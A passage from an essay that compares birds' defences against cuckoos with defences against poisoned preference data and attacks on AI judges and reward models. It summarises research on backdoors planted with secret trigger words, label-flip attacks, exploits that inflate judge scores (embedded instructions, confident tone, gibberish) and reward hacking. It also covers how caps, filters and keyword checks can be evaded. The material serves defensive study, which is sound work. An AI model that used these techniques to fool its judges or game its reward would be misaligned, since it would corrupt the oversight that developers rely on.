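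Recording where each comparison came from helps staff clean up after poisoning, though it doesn't keep poisoned data out. If they discover one planted comparison, they can remove everything from the same contributor and retrain the model. The record can also show who contributed to more than one stage of training. Those contributors deserve a closer look, because the backdoors that Sanderson and colleagues planted survived best when two stages shared a trigger. The record is less useful if the attacker uses many false names, or if the data came from a public collection with no record of its contributors.

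A cap on each user's influence on training resembles the warblers' time limit, because the developer doesn't have to recognise an attacker. In one of the experiments by Hilel and colleagues, a single user cast 200 of the 2,000 votes in the training set. If the developer had counted only ten votes from each user, and no honest user had cast more than that, the attacker's share would have fallen from 10% to about 0.6%. The attacker would then need 20 accounts to have 200 votes counted, so the cap depends on checks that stop one person from opening many accounts.

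Like the time limit, a cap does little harm if honest contributors never reach it. Ordinary users may cast only a few votes each, but a paid annotator's job is to label many comparisons. In Rando and Tramèr's data, 0.5% of the comparisons was 212, the number each annotator would label if 200 people shared the work equally. A cap low enough to stop a dishonest annotator from corrupting the reward model would therefore also stop honest ones from doing their job. A cap could still help protect the final model, which took about ten times as many altered comparisons to corrupt.

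A cap on the total also does not stop an attacker who concentrates on one subject. Ten votes are a tiny share of 2,000, but they may be the only votes about an invented animal. A developer could instead require several unconnected people to support any new claim or unusual word before it affects training. This would slow the model's learning about rare subjects, because few honest people mention them.

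### Training that tolerates flipped labels

Some training methods also limit an attacker's influence without identifying the attacker. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) developed one in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* for DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons between answers. It builds on their earlier finding that, in a simplified model, flipping a label changes a comparison's effect on training by a fixed amount, which is larger when the two answers are very different and is the same whichever answer the label favours. A developer can therefore work out which flips would do the most damage without knowing which labels are false.

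The basic version, called trimming, removes the comparisons whose flips would matter most. Suppose that there are $N$ comparisons, and that an attacker has flipped at most $K$ of them. The developer removes the $K$ with the largest possible effect. Yang and colleagues prove that the total pull on training then differs from that of the full, clean data by no more than

$$B + \frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}$$

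Here the pull is an average over the comparisons used, $B$ is the distortion from losing good comparisons, and $\delta$ is the largest effect that flipping one of the remaining comparisons could have. As with the warblers, the defence does some harm even when there is no attack. The developer also has to guess $K$, as a warbler has to judge how common cuckoos are. If the guess is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the developer throws away good data needlessly.

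They tested the method on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit with 30% of the labels flipped, which they call a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The table shows how far each trained model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean data, so lower numbers are better. The penalty in some rows discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. The targeted attack chose flips that pushed the model in the opposite direction to the clean data.

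| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the largest effect | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty alone | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, designed for shifts in the data | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

No method was best against all three attacks. Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that trimming removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons, along with many good ones, and did worse than no defence. The correction for random errors was the best method when the errors were random, but it did far worse than ordinary DPO when an attacker had chosen them. A developer who mistakes an attack for random error and applies this correction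 could therefore make the damage much greater.

The defences also look less attractive against smaller attacks. In a further test on three data sets, the versions with a penalty did better than ordinary DPO when the attacker had flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, but worse at 5%. Most poisoning experiments on preference data altered 5% or less. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defences because the test averages over ordinary prompts, and a backdoor that appears only with a secret word would hardly affect that average, however harmful it was. The guarantee also applies only to the simplified model, and Yang and colleagues describe their tests on more complex models as preliminary.

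### What a filter throws away

A filter for poisoned comparisons can miss some of them and discard clean ones, just as a warbler can accept a cuckoo egg or reject one of its own. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, 500 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 70% of the poisoned ones but also discards 10% of the clean ones. It removes 350 poisoned comparisons and 9,950 clean ones. Only about one in 29 of the discarded comparisons was poisoned, and 150 poisoned ones remain in the data.

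These error rates are close to the reed warblers' own. The warblers find the cuckoo's egg 70% of the time, and in unparasitised nests they lose about 9% of their eggs to their own mistakes. When only one nest in 200 has a cuckoo, a warbler should clearly not try to reject well-matched eggs, but the developer may still be right to use the filter.

One reason is that many comparisons give the reward model much the same information, so each additional one adds less than the one before. If the model's error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, a common pattern in statistics, losing 10% of the clean comparisons raises the error by only about 5%. By contrast, a warbler that loses one of its four eggs loses about a quarter of its brood.

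Tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that the loss can be small. When they trimmed 48,000 comparisons from a data set that no one had attacked, the trained model's distance from the ordinary one was 0.018, about a ninth of the damage that the flips with the largest effect did to an undefended model.

A developer can also replace what the filter removes, whereas a warbler can't get back its own egg once it has thrown it out. Another option is to pay people to check the 10,300 suspects before deleting any. The check can happen at any time before training, just as the tits can wait until incubation.

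The filter discards about 28 good comparisons for every bad one, so it is worth using if a bad comparison hurts more than 28 good ones help. A comparison that helps plant a backdoor in a widely used model could easily do that much harm, but one careless label among thousands would not.

Discarding 10% of the clean data does more harm if most of the discarded comparisons are of one kind. A filter for unusual text will tend to remove rare languages and specialist subjects. If 1,000 of the comparisons were in a minority language, the filter could discard 900 of them and raise the share of clean data lost by less than one percentage point, but the reward model would have only 100 left to learn that language from. Losing a tenth of the data can also do more harm when the data set is small. An assistant's memory may hold only a few dozen notes about its user, and the discarded notes could include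 the one that records an allergy.

The 150 poisoned comparisons that remain could be enough for an attack if they all contain the same secret word. Guo and colleagues, who used a different kind of training, needed only about 200 poisoned prompts. An attacker who expects the filter can also plant more. If the filter always catches 70%, the attacker needs to plant about 1,670 poisoned comparisons for 500 to get through. If the filter judges each comparison against the rest of the data, its catch rate may fall as the poison becomes more common. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African host, similarly becomes less likely to reject foreign eggs as they make up more of its clutch.

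Wrongful rejections do a different kind of harm when the filter screens people's work instead of training data. Suppose an employer uses an AI judge to read 1,000 job applications, ten of which contain text written to manipulate it, and a filter with the same error rates rejects suspects automatically. It would stop seven of the manipulators and turn away 99 honest applicants. The employer might still fill the job easily from the many good applications left. But each of the 99 would lose their only chance at it, and for them another person's application is no replacement, just as a warbler can't replace an egg of its own that it wrongly rejects.

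## Signatures, passwords and checks that differ from one another

A host cannot control how well a parasite forges its eggs, but it makes fewer mistakes in rejecting forgeries if its own eggs look alike and differ from those of other females. A forgery good enough for one nest then fails in the next. Biologists call these distinctive eggs signatures.

### A forgery that matches the average nest

The fork-tailed drongo, the bird that steals food with false alarms, is itself parasitised by the African cuckoo. Drongo eggs range from white to reddish-brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched, but each female lays one type all her life. The cuckoos' eggs vary in the same way. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, measured how well the two match in southern Zambia. According to a model of bird vision, a drongo could not tell the average colours apart. A statistical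 program correctly identified which species had laid an egg about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by guessing.

To find out which eggs drongos reject, the researchers replaced one egg in each of 114 nests with another drongo's egg, which stood in for a cuckoo's. The drongos rejected 76 and accepted 38. The researchers had chosen eggs that were hard to tell from the nest's own, because they estimated that drongos would accept only about 10 of 114 randomly chosen eggs, too few to show how accepted eggs differ from rejected ones.

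They then looked for a rule that predicted these decisions. The best one combined five measures of an egg's pattern, such as the number of markings and how much of the shell they cover, into one distance between the host's egg $h$ and the foreign egg $c$:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{5}(h_i - c_i)^2}$$

The larger $D$ was, the more likely the drongos were to reject the egg. A big difference in any one measure makes $D$ large, so a drongo that follows this rule can detect one cuckoo egg by its speckles and another by its lack of them.

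Lund and colleagues paired real cuckoo eggs with real drongo eggs at random 1,000 times and used the rule to predict how often drongos would reject the cuckoo egg. The predicted rejection rate was 93.7%. It fell to 35.9% for an imaginary population in which every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo laid the average cuckoo egg. On average, the cuckoo eggs match the drongo eggs equally well in both cases, so most of the drongos' protection comes from the variety among their eggs.

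The exact figures are less certain than the contrast between them. The simulation used only 28 independent cuckoo eggs, and the rule explained about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions. The researchers found cuckoo eggs in 17% of 196 drongo nests. Some of these eggs may have been laid too recently for the drongos to have rejected them, but 17% is high for a host that rejects nearly all cuckoo eggs.

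If the prediction is right, drongos accept about 1.3 of the 20 eggs a cuckoo lays each year. Only about a fifth of drongo nests survive, so the cuckoo raises one chick every four years. The same calculation for the common cuckoo gives more than five chicks a year.

### Consistent eggs and distinctive eggs

For eggs to carry a signature, those in one clutch must look alike and differ from those in other clutches. If a drongo's own eggs varied a lot, an odd egg might well be hers, and she would have to tolerate it. If all drongos laid identical eggs, one good forgery would work in every nest.

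Hosts can be distinctive by varying more in each feature or by combining features unpredictably. Suppose a species' eggs have four background colours and four spot sizes. If each colour always comes with the same spot size, there are four types of egg, and a parasite that lays at random finds a match in one nest out of four. If colour and spot size vary independently, there are 16 types, and the parasite finds a match in one nest out of 16, although neither feature varies more than before.

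Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, tested whether hosts lay eggs that are both consistent within a clutch and distinct from those in other clutches. They measured eggs from 25 species of African warblers and weavers, 15 of which had parasites in the study area. Among the species with parasites, those with more consistent clutches had more predictable combinations of egg features. The species without parasites showed no such trade-off. A likely reason is that either trait reduces the number of parasites that succeed, which weakens the evolutionary pressure to improve the other.

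In the same study, species whose individual egg features varied more between females also had less consistent clutches, whether or not they had parasites. This suggests that birds may be physically unable to produce a wide range of egg colours and patterns across a species without some variation within each clutch.

A host can also compensate for ordinary eggs by looking more carefully. The cuckoo finch, another African brood parasite, uses several small warblers that build similar nests in the same Zambian grassland. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, swapped eggs between nests of the same species and measured each egg's colour and pattern on a common scale. The table gives the average difference between two females' eggs and the smallest difference that usually led to rejection. (To limit the influence of unusual cases, they took the value that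 a quarter of the rejected eggs fell below.)

| Host | Difference between females | Smallest difference usually rejected | Predicted rejection of cuckoo finch eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 0.65 | 0.47 | 49% |
| Rattling cisticola | 0.46 | 0.37 | No cuckoo finch eggs found |
| Red-faced cisticola | 0.38 | 0.28 | 52% |

The prinia has the most variable eggs but is the worst at telling foreign eggs from its own, while the red-faced cisticola has the least variable eggs and is the best at spotting foreign ones. The two strategies work about equally well against real cuckoo finch eggs. However, the cisticola's figure is based on only seven cuckoo finch eggs, some of which matched so well that cisticolas would almost certainly have accepted them in some nests.

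The measure of discrimination could also be misleading, because a species with more varied eggs may have received stranger ones in the experiment. Spottiswoode and Stevens tried to prevent this by giving every species difficult choices. They suggest that the rattling cisticola, which is intermediate on both measures, is a former host that combined both defences to defeat the parasite.

### A call taught in the egg

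Superb fairy-wrens may teach their chicks a signature call. In *Embryonic Learning of Vocal Passwords in Superb Fairy-Wrens Reveals Intruder Cuckoo Nestlings* (2012), Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues reported that females call to their eggs and that the chicks later beg with elements of the same call. When the researchers swapped clutches between nests, the chicks' calls resembled the foster mother's more than the genetic mother's, which suggests that they had learned the call before hatching. The calls of cuckoo chicks were the least similar. Adults responded more to recordings of chicks from their own nest than to recordings of other fairy-wren chicks or cuckoos.

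A cuckoo embryo in the nest can also hear the call, but it has less time to learn it because it hatches sooner. Teaching a password also avoids the danger in Lotem's argument, because a fairy-wren has its standard before any chick hatches.

It is less clear whether the password makes fairy-wrens desert cuckoos. The recordings tested how adults respond to a sound. Fairy-wrens still raise most of the Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks in their nests, and when they do desert, the cause can be something else, such as a chick being alone in the nest. This cuckoo's chicks also adjust their calls after hatching, so they may be able to correct a poor initial match. A 2016 study of a related species, the red-backed fairy-wren, found that parents brought more food when chicks imitated their mother's call better. Parents may therefore use the match to judge the condition of their own chicks as well as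 to detect strangers.

Similarly, a developer can give each trusted annotator a cryptographic key to sign the comparisons they submit. Unlike a begging call, a signature has to be exactly right, and a forger without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid one. But a signature only identifies who sent a comparison, so it doesn't stop a dishonest annotator with a valid key from submitting false ones.

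### One attack against ten judges

Many organisations that share one AI judge are like the imaginary drongos that all lay the same egg. A text that fools the judge at one organisation will probably fool it at the others. A developer could get the protection that real drongos have by keeping several judges with different weaknesses and choosing one at random for each submission.

Suppose that there are $k$ judges and that an attacker has written a text that fools one of them, without knowing which one the developer will choose. If a share $t$ of such attacks fools every judge, and the rest fool only the judge they were written for, the attacker's chance of success is

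$$P = t + \frac{1-t}{k}$$

| Share of attacks that fool every judge | 1 judge | 10 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 100% | 28% | 20.8% |
| 60% | 100% | 64% | 60.4% |

If the judges have no weakness in common, ten of them cut the attacker's success rate to 10%. If 60% of attacks fool them all, ten judges cut it only to 64%, and another 90 make almost no difference. A developer with ten similar judges would gain much more by making them less alike than by adding more. The drongos' predicted acceptance rate of 6.3% matches an attacker's success rate against 16 judges with no shared weakness.

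The formula also applies only to a single attempt. If $t$ is zero and the attacker can submit the same text seven times, with a new judge each time, the chance that at least one judge accepts it is $1 - 0.9^7$, or 52%. The developer can prevent this by sending every copy of a text to the same judge. Alternatively, all ten judges can read every text and vote. A text that fools only one of them then fails, and the attacker's chance of success falls to $t$, but each verdict takes ten readings instead of one.

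### How often an attack on one judge works on another

Experiments differ widely in how well attacks transfer from one reward model to another. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write bad answers that leading reward models would score highly. Human raters judged 79% to 100% of the attacks successful, depending on the target. Each of the three targets had its own weakness, and the attacks transferred weakly or not at all. One target gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

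This suggests that $t$ is close to zero, but the design of the attack made this result more likely. The attacking model earned reward when its target gave a high score and lost reward when a second reward model did. For the largest target, Nvidia's Nemotron 340B, the second model was Llama-Nemotron 70B, which was also a target, so the training discouraged answers that fooled both. The attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B used a different second model and did not work on Nemotron 340B either, which is better evidence that the two have different weaknesses.

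In *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), Yang, Hooi and colleagues attacked AI judges by making up to 25 changes to an answer's style, such as its length or tone, and learning from the judge's scores which changes worked. The attack raised the score in more than 65% of cases, typically by one or two points on a nine-point scale. Each judge had its own pattern of weaknesses, and a strategy learned on one did not readily transfer to another. But the researchers cite earlier findings that AI judges tend to favour longer answers, and an attacker can exploit a general preference like this without knowing anything about the particular judge.

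Embedded instructions seem to transfer better. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) tested several ways of inserting them into the text being judged. According to Al Masoud and colleagues' summary of these experiments, 50% to 63% of attacks transferred between open-source judges. This may be because every judge must follow instructions well, whereas favouring answers without punctuation is an accident of one model's training. The abstracts that Li and colleagues tuned to one AI reviewer fall in between, since they often worked on another reviewer but less often than on the first.

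In the same experiments, attacks succeeded against 15% to 27% of verdicts by committees of five different models and 10% to 19% of verdicts by committees of seven. These rates are well below the transfer rates because an attack that transfers from one judge to another may still not fool most of the committee. Committees of different models were also significantly more robust than committees of the same kind of model.

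A committee can also be easier to fool than a single judge. If seven judges decide by majority and each falls for attacks independently of the others, the majority falls for only 13% of attacks when each judge falls for 30%, but for 71% when each falls for 60%. Voting therefore helps only when most members can resist most attacks on their own.

### Panels that make the same mistakes

Judges rarely err independently, even when no one is attacking them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if they had erred independently.

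A standard formula from survey statistics converts such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. If $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the equivalent number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For Kohli's panel, $\rho$ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this number above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) used the formula on a panel that checks labels for online products. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used it on judges that choose the better of two answers.

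| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: combinations of models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

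A panel with more independent judges is not always more accurate. The panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok together were right 93.3%, because nearly half of the larger panel were much weaker models. Kohli's nine judges were right on 72.0% of the questions, barely more than the 71.8% their best judge got alone. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

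Shared mistakes matter more when someone is searching for them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what happens when a developer averages the scores of several judges. In a simple version, judge $j$ gives an answer the score

$$s_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the answer's real quality, $c$ is an error that all the judges share and $u_j$ is that judge's own error. With enough judges, the individual errors cancel out in the average, but $c$ remains in full. It also cannot be detected from the scores. If every judge adds two points for a confident tone, the scores look exactly as they would if confident answers really were two points better. To find the error, the developer needs outside evidence, such as answers that a program or a person has checked.

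In the paper's tests, averaging the judges' scores gave a small but real gain. Five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The answer with the best average score was correct for 10% of the problems, about three percentage points more than for a typical single judge. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average. The task was hard for any judge, because the small model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right.

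Averaging also failed to stop reward hacking in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). The reward came from four small language models, including the one being trained. It rose more smoothly than with a single judge, but training still collapsed at a late stage.

Disagreement between reward models can be more useful than their average score. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in the random order of their data, then compared the models' disagreement about each answer with the answer's quality. For ordinary answers, there was almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.05). For answers from their attacking model, more disagreement went with much lower quality (−0.70). A developer could therefore treat strong disagreement as a warning of an attack, but not as a general measure of quality. The test favoured this idea because the attack was designed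 to make the reward models disagree. Disagreement would not reveal an attack that fooled both models.

### Whether models from the same base differ enough

Developers often build a group of reward models by training copies of one language model on the same comparisons in different orders. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that a group can prevent reward hacking if its members' errors are unbiased, but warns that models from the same base may share errors that averaging cannot remove. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2023 study in which groups whose members already differed before the final stage of training worked better than groups whose members differed only in that stage, though even in the better groups, members shared some failures.

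Hossain and colleagues found that a second judge adds little to a panel if it differs from the first only in its random seed. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge added the equivalent of only 0.11 independent judges.

Using judges from different companies does not reliably solve the problem either. Among the leading models, the error correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open one, it was only 0.07. Some of the overlap among the leading models may come from the test itself. When the official answer to a question is wrong, all good judges appear to make the same mistake, and these cases make up a larger share of the errors when a judge is right 92% of the time than when it is less accurate. Wrong official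 answers hardly changed the correlation for the small models, but those models make many more mistakes of their own.

Copies of one base model are too similar to protect each other much, and the same may be true of models from different companies. Drongos evolved eggs that differ from one another because a rare type of egg is harder for cuckoos to match. AI companies have little comparable reason to make their models make different mistakes, since they compete on the same tests.

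### Rotating judges and keeping them private

An easier way to vary the judges is to keep one model and change its instructions. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, picks a judge prompt at random for each call so that the model under training cannot adapt to a single prompt. Evidence is mixed on how much a new prompt changes a judge. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same model family had an error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so a new family added more variety than a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues found the same on one set of comparisons, but on another, two judges using the same model with different prompts shared slightly fewer errors than two judges using different models.

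Organisations can also vary the criteria. If one employer asks the judge to look for careful record-keeping and another for patience with angry customers, an applicant can't send both the same manipulative letter and expect it to work equally well. But if both employers use the same model and it overrates a confident tone, it may still do so under both sets of criteria.

Varied judges also have to be consistent, as the eggs within one drongo's clutch do. If some judges are stricter than others, giving each applicant for a job a different judge makes the result depend partly on luck. An employer could avoid this by using the same judge for every applicant to one job and a different judge for the next. An attacker could still fool the judge for one job, but would have to start again for the next.

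Secrecy matters more for AI judges than for drongos. A cuckoo can't change her eggs to match the drongo eggs she sees, but an attacker who knows which judge will read a text can rewrite it for that judge. Using varied judges therefore gives little protection unless the choice of judge stays private. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists possible defences against reward hacking that include keeping some judges out of training and limiting the feedback that developers reveal.

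Both measures would also hinder an outsider, because the style attack and the gibberish attack both rely on the judge's scores. An attacker who has to practise on a public model instead succeeds with a probability of only about $t$. But attackers can learn a little more about the private judge from every grade it gives out.

A check that is not a language model may share fewer of a judge's weaknesses. *AgentTune* includes a simple program for answers that are supposed to rely on retrieved documents. If an answer has no words in common with the documents, the program caps the judge's score at 0.2. A confident tone does not affect this program, but an attacker who knows the rule can get past it by copying a few words from the documents.

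## Which defences have lasted

A check can pass every test and then fail once attackers learn its rule. A defence can last in the sense that it keeps working while its opponent adapts, or in the sense that it survives a long period without an opponent, when keeping it brings no benefit. A defence that lasts in one sense may not last in the other. Some birds have kept a defence for a century without cuckoos, while others reject crude fake eggs almost every time but accept the eggs of the parasite that actually uses their nests.

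### Five kinds of arms race

Kilner and Langmore (2011), in *Cuckoos versus hosts in insects and birds*, compared birds with social insects such as ants, whose colonies also raise intruders' young. They found the same five kinds of arms race in both groups.

| What the parasite does | How hosts respond | Who tends to win |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by force | Stronger weapons and armour | Hosts can win |
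| Gets in unnoticed | Watching for the parasite and exposing it | Parasites |
| Copies one host species | Signatures that differ between individuals or colonies | Hosts can win |
| Copies several host species | Signatures that a parasite can match only by specialising | Hosts can win |
| Hides from the host's senses | Simpler signatures, so that foreign items stand out | Parasites |

In this comparison, a parasite wins if it usually gets past the defences and into the nest. Guarding fails against stealth because reed warblers have to leave the nest to feed, and the cuckoo can choose when to come. Some Australian bronze-cuckoos instead hide their eggs, laying dark ones in dark, roofed nests where the hosts can hardly see them. Having distinctive eggs doesn't help a host here, because it can't reject an egg it hasn't noticed.

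A parasite that mimics its host's eggs has to match colours that can change. Spottiswoode and Stevens compared eggs laid at one Zambian site over 40 years and found that the colours had shifted in both the prinia and its parasite, the cuckoo finch. A 2022 genetic study by Spottiswoode and colleagues showed that a female cuckoo finch inherits her egg colour only from her mother. She therefore can't combine the colours of two family lines, and some prinias lay olive-green eggs that cuckoo finches have so far failed to copy.

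Theorists have mostly modelled the contests of force and the copying of a single host, so the conclusions about the other three rest mainly on field cases. Those cases probably understate how often hosts win, because a species that has driven its parasite away is hard to recognise as a former host.

### How one defence affects another

Kilner and Langmore describe four outcomes for hosts, including successful resistance, multiple lines of defence and acceptance of the parasite. Drongos seem to resist so well that the parasite seldom succeeds, with a predicted rejection rate of 93.7%. Reed warblers have several defences. They mob cuckoos, reject eggs and occasionally desert chicks.

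The fourth outcome is tolerance, in which the host raises the parasite but loses less. Magpies that live alongside great spotted cuckoos lay more but smaller eggs than magpies elsewhere, which may help more of their own young survive beside the cuckoo chick. Kilner and Langmore regard tolerance as something parasites impose on hosts. It is possible only if the parasite spares some of the host's young. A common cuckoo chick spares none, so laying more eggs doesn't help its host.

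Hosts differ greatly in how many defences they have. Kilner and Langmore suggest that the number depends on whether one defence mainly promotes others or mainly makes them unnecessary, so that the others decay.

Mobbing can reduce the need for egg rejection and also alert a warbler to when it is needed. Suppose that cuckoos would lay in 40% of unguarded nests and that mobbing reduces this to 10%. Rejecting a well-matched egg is worthwhile only when the risk of parasitism is above about 19%, so successful mobbing makes rejection not worthwhile at the average nest. But a warbler that has mobbed a cuckoo knows that one has been nearby, and the risk at its nest may be high enough to justify rejection.

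A failed defence can also promote a later one. Large-billed gerygones throw out cuckoo chicks, which they encounter only because they accept cuckoo eggs. A successful early defence can instead discourage later ones. A developer whose first filter stops most attacks will rarely see the later checks catch anything, and may stop paying for them.

### Hosts that have lived without cuckoos

People brought the red-billed leiothrix, an Asian songbird, to Hawaii in 1911. Hawaii has no cuckoos. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes*, put white model eggs into leiothrix nests there and in southern China, where several species of cuckoo live. Excluding one deserted nest in each place, the Hawaiian birds rejected the egg in all 17 nests and the Chinese birds in all 19, usually within a day.

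The birds' own eggs did differ between the two places. In Hawaii, the background colour varied less between clutches in saturation and brightness, and the eggs within a clutch were less alike. Both differences would make a cuckoo's forgery harder to detect. (One measure of hue went the other way.)

The study compares two places rather than following one population over time. Nobody has reported cuckoo eggs in leiothrix nests in southern China, although leiothrixes are regular hosts in India. The birds released in Hawaii might also have carried genes for only some of the original egg colours. Yang and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, because people released birds several times and the population is now large. It also wouldn't easily explain why eggs laid by the same female have become less alike.

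People took African village weavers to Mauritius and Hispaniola, where no parasite copies their eggs. David Lahti found that the birds there were still about as good at telling eggs apart, but their own eggs had become less distinctive and less consistent, so a foreign egg stood out less. This could explain why the Hispaniolan birds had seemed to lose their defence in earlier studies, which reported that they rejected fewer foreign eggs.

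| Host | Time with few or no parasites | Response to foreign eggs | The host's own eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed warbler, Wicken Fen | About 27 years of cuckoo decline | Rejection of unlike eggs fell from about 75% to 19% | Not compared |
| Red-billed leiothrix, Hawaii | About 100 years | Rejected in 17 of 17 nests | Less distinctive, less consistent |
| Village weaver, Mauritius | Over 100 years | Recognition intact | Less consistent |
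| Village weaver, Hispaniola | Over 200 years | Recognition intact | Less distinctive, less consistent |
| Bohemian waxwing, North America | Perhaps 3 million years | All tested birds rejected | Not compared |

The waxwing figure, which Brian Peer and colleagues published in 2011, is much less certain than the others. It depends on the assumptions that the waxwings inherited egg rejection from an ancestor they share with cedar waxwings, and that no brood parasite has laid eggs in their nests since.

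How fast an unused defence disappears should depend on what it costs. In the simplest model, each bird either has the inherited habit of rejecting eggs or lacks it, and the habit reduces the number of its offspring by a fraction $s$. If a share $p_0$ of the birds have the habit at first, the share $p_n$ after $n$ generations is given by

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1-s)^n$$

Suppose 99% of the leiothrix had the habit in 1911 and a generation takes two years, so that 50 generations have passed. About 98% would still have the habit if it reduced fitness by 1%, but only about 34% would if it reduced fitness by 10%. The Hawaiian result therefore makes a large reduction very unlikely but is consistent with a small one or none. In 18 Chinese nests that the researchers visited without adding an egg, the birds rejected none of their own, which also suggests the reduction is small.

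Reed warblers would lose much more. On Davies's figures, a warbler that always tried to reject well-matched eggs would lose about 10% of its own eggs in nests without a cuckoo. But the decline in rejection at Wicken Fen probably happened because individual birds adjusted to the risk, so the warblers may still have the defence even though they seldom use it.

Even a defence that survives intact may not work against the current parasite. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure‐Winged Magpies (Cyanopica cyanus) Across China*, added red or blue model eggs to magpie nests at three sites. The magpies rejected nearly all of them, including at two sites with no recorded parasitism. At the third site, near Wuhan, Asian koels had laid in 10 of 242 nests. The magpies rejected none of the koel eggs, which look very similar to magpie eggs, at least to humans.

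The two sites without recorded parasitism are weaker evidence that a defence can survive without a threat. The researchers watched them for only one season, and they often heard Indian cuckoos near one of them. The magpies at the other had spread there from lower altitudes in recent decades and may have brought the defence with them. But the contrast near Wuhan shows that an easy test can mislead, because a researcher who used only blue eggs would have concluded that those magpies had an almost perfect defence.

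### Why parasites survive good defences

A parasite that can no longer fool one host can move to another. In Japan, common cuckoos began to parasitize azure-winged magpies after the two species' ranges overlapped. The magpies rejected no cuckoo eggs at first, according to studies that Yang and colleagues cite, but within 20 years they rejected 30% to 60%. In another case, magpies newly exposed to great spotted cuckoos rejected none of their eggs at first and 10% ten years later. Yang and colleagues think these changes were too fast for genetic evolution and suggest that the birds learned from one another. A new host may therefore be easy to exploit for only a few decades.

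A parasite may also get around one host's defences by using another host that is easier to fool. Ants raise Alcon blue butterfly caterpillars, which have surface chemicals similar to those of the ants' own young. *A Mosaic of Chemical Coevolution in a Large Blue Butterfly* (2008), by David Nash and colleagues, found that the closer the match, the more easily the butterflies exploited a colony. One host species seemed to be evolving different surface chemicals. A second did not, probably because its populations interbreed widely, so ants from places without the butterfly keep diluting any local defence. The paper suggests that the butterfly can use the second species when the first becomes hard to fool.

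Defences against cuckoos also vary from place to place. Great tits in Europe, where the common cuckoo is probably too big to lay in their nest holes, hardly recognise foreign eggs. Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that great tits in southern China, where there are smaller cuckoos, reject all foreign eggs, and that the rejection rate falls to 52% further north. Birds that move can bring weak defences into places where parasites are common.

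A parasite can eventually return to its old hosts if their defences decay after it leaves. If the defences last as long as the waxwings' defence seems to have, the parasite has to find new hosts or evolve better mimicry. Rönkä, Eroukhmanoff and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond genes‐for‐behaviour*, treat the future of these arms races as an open question. They note that finding the genes behind a wild animal's behaviour is still rarely feasible. Without such evidence, it's hard to tell whether a population has lost a defence or merely stopped using it.

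### When rejecting an egg brings retaliation

In 1979 Amotz Zahavi suggested that some hosts accept parasites because the parasites destroy the nests of those that don't. Manuel Soler and colleagues found support for this in Spain in 1995. Magpies that had ejected a great spotted cuckoo's egg lost their nests much more often than magpies that had kept one.

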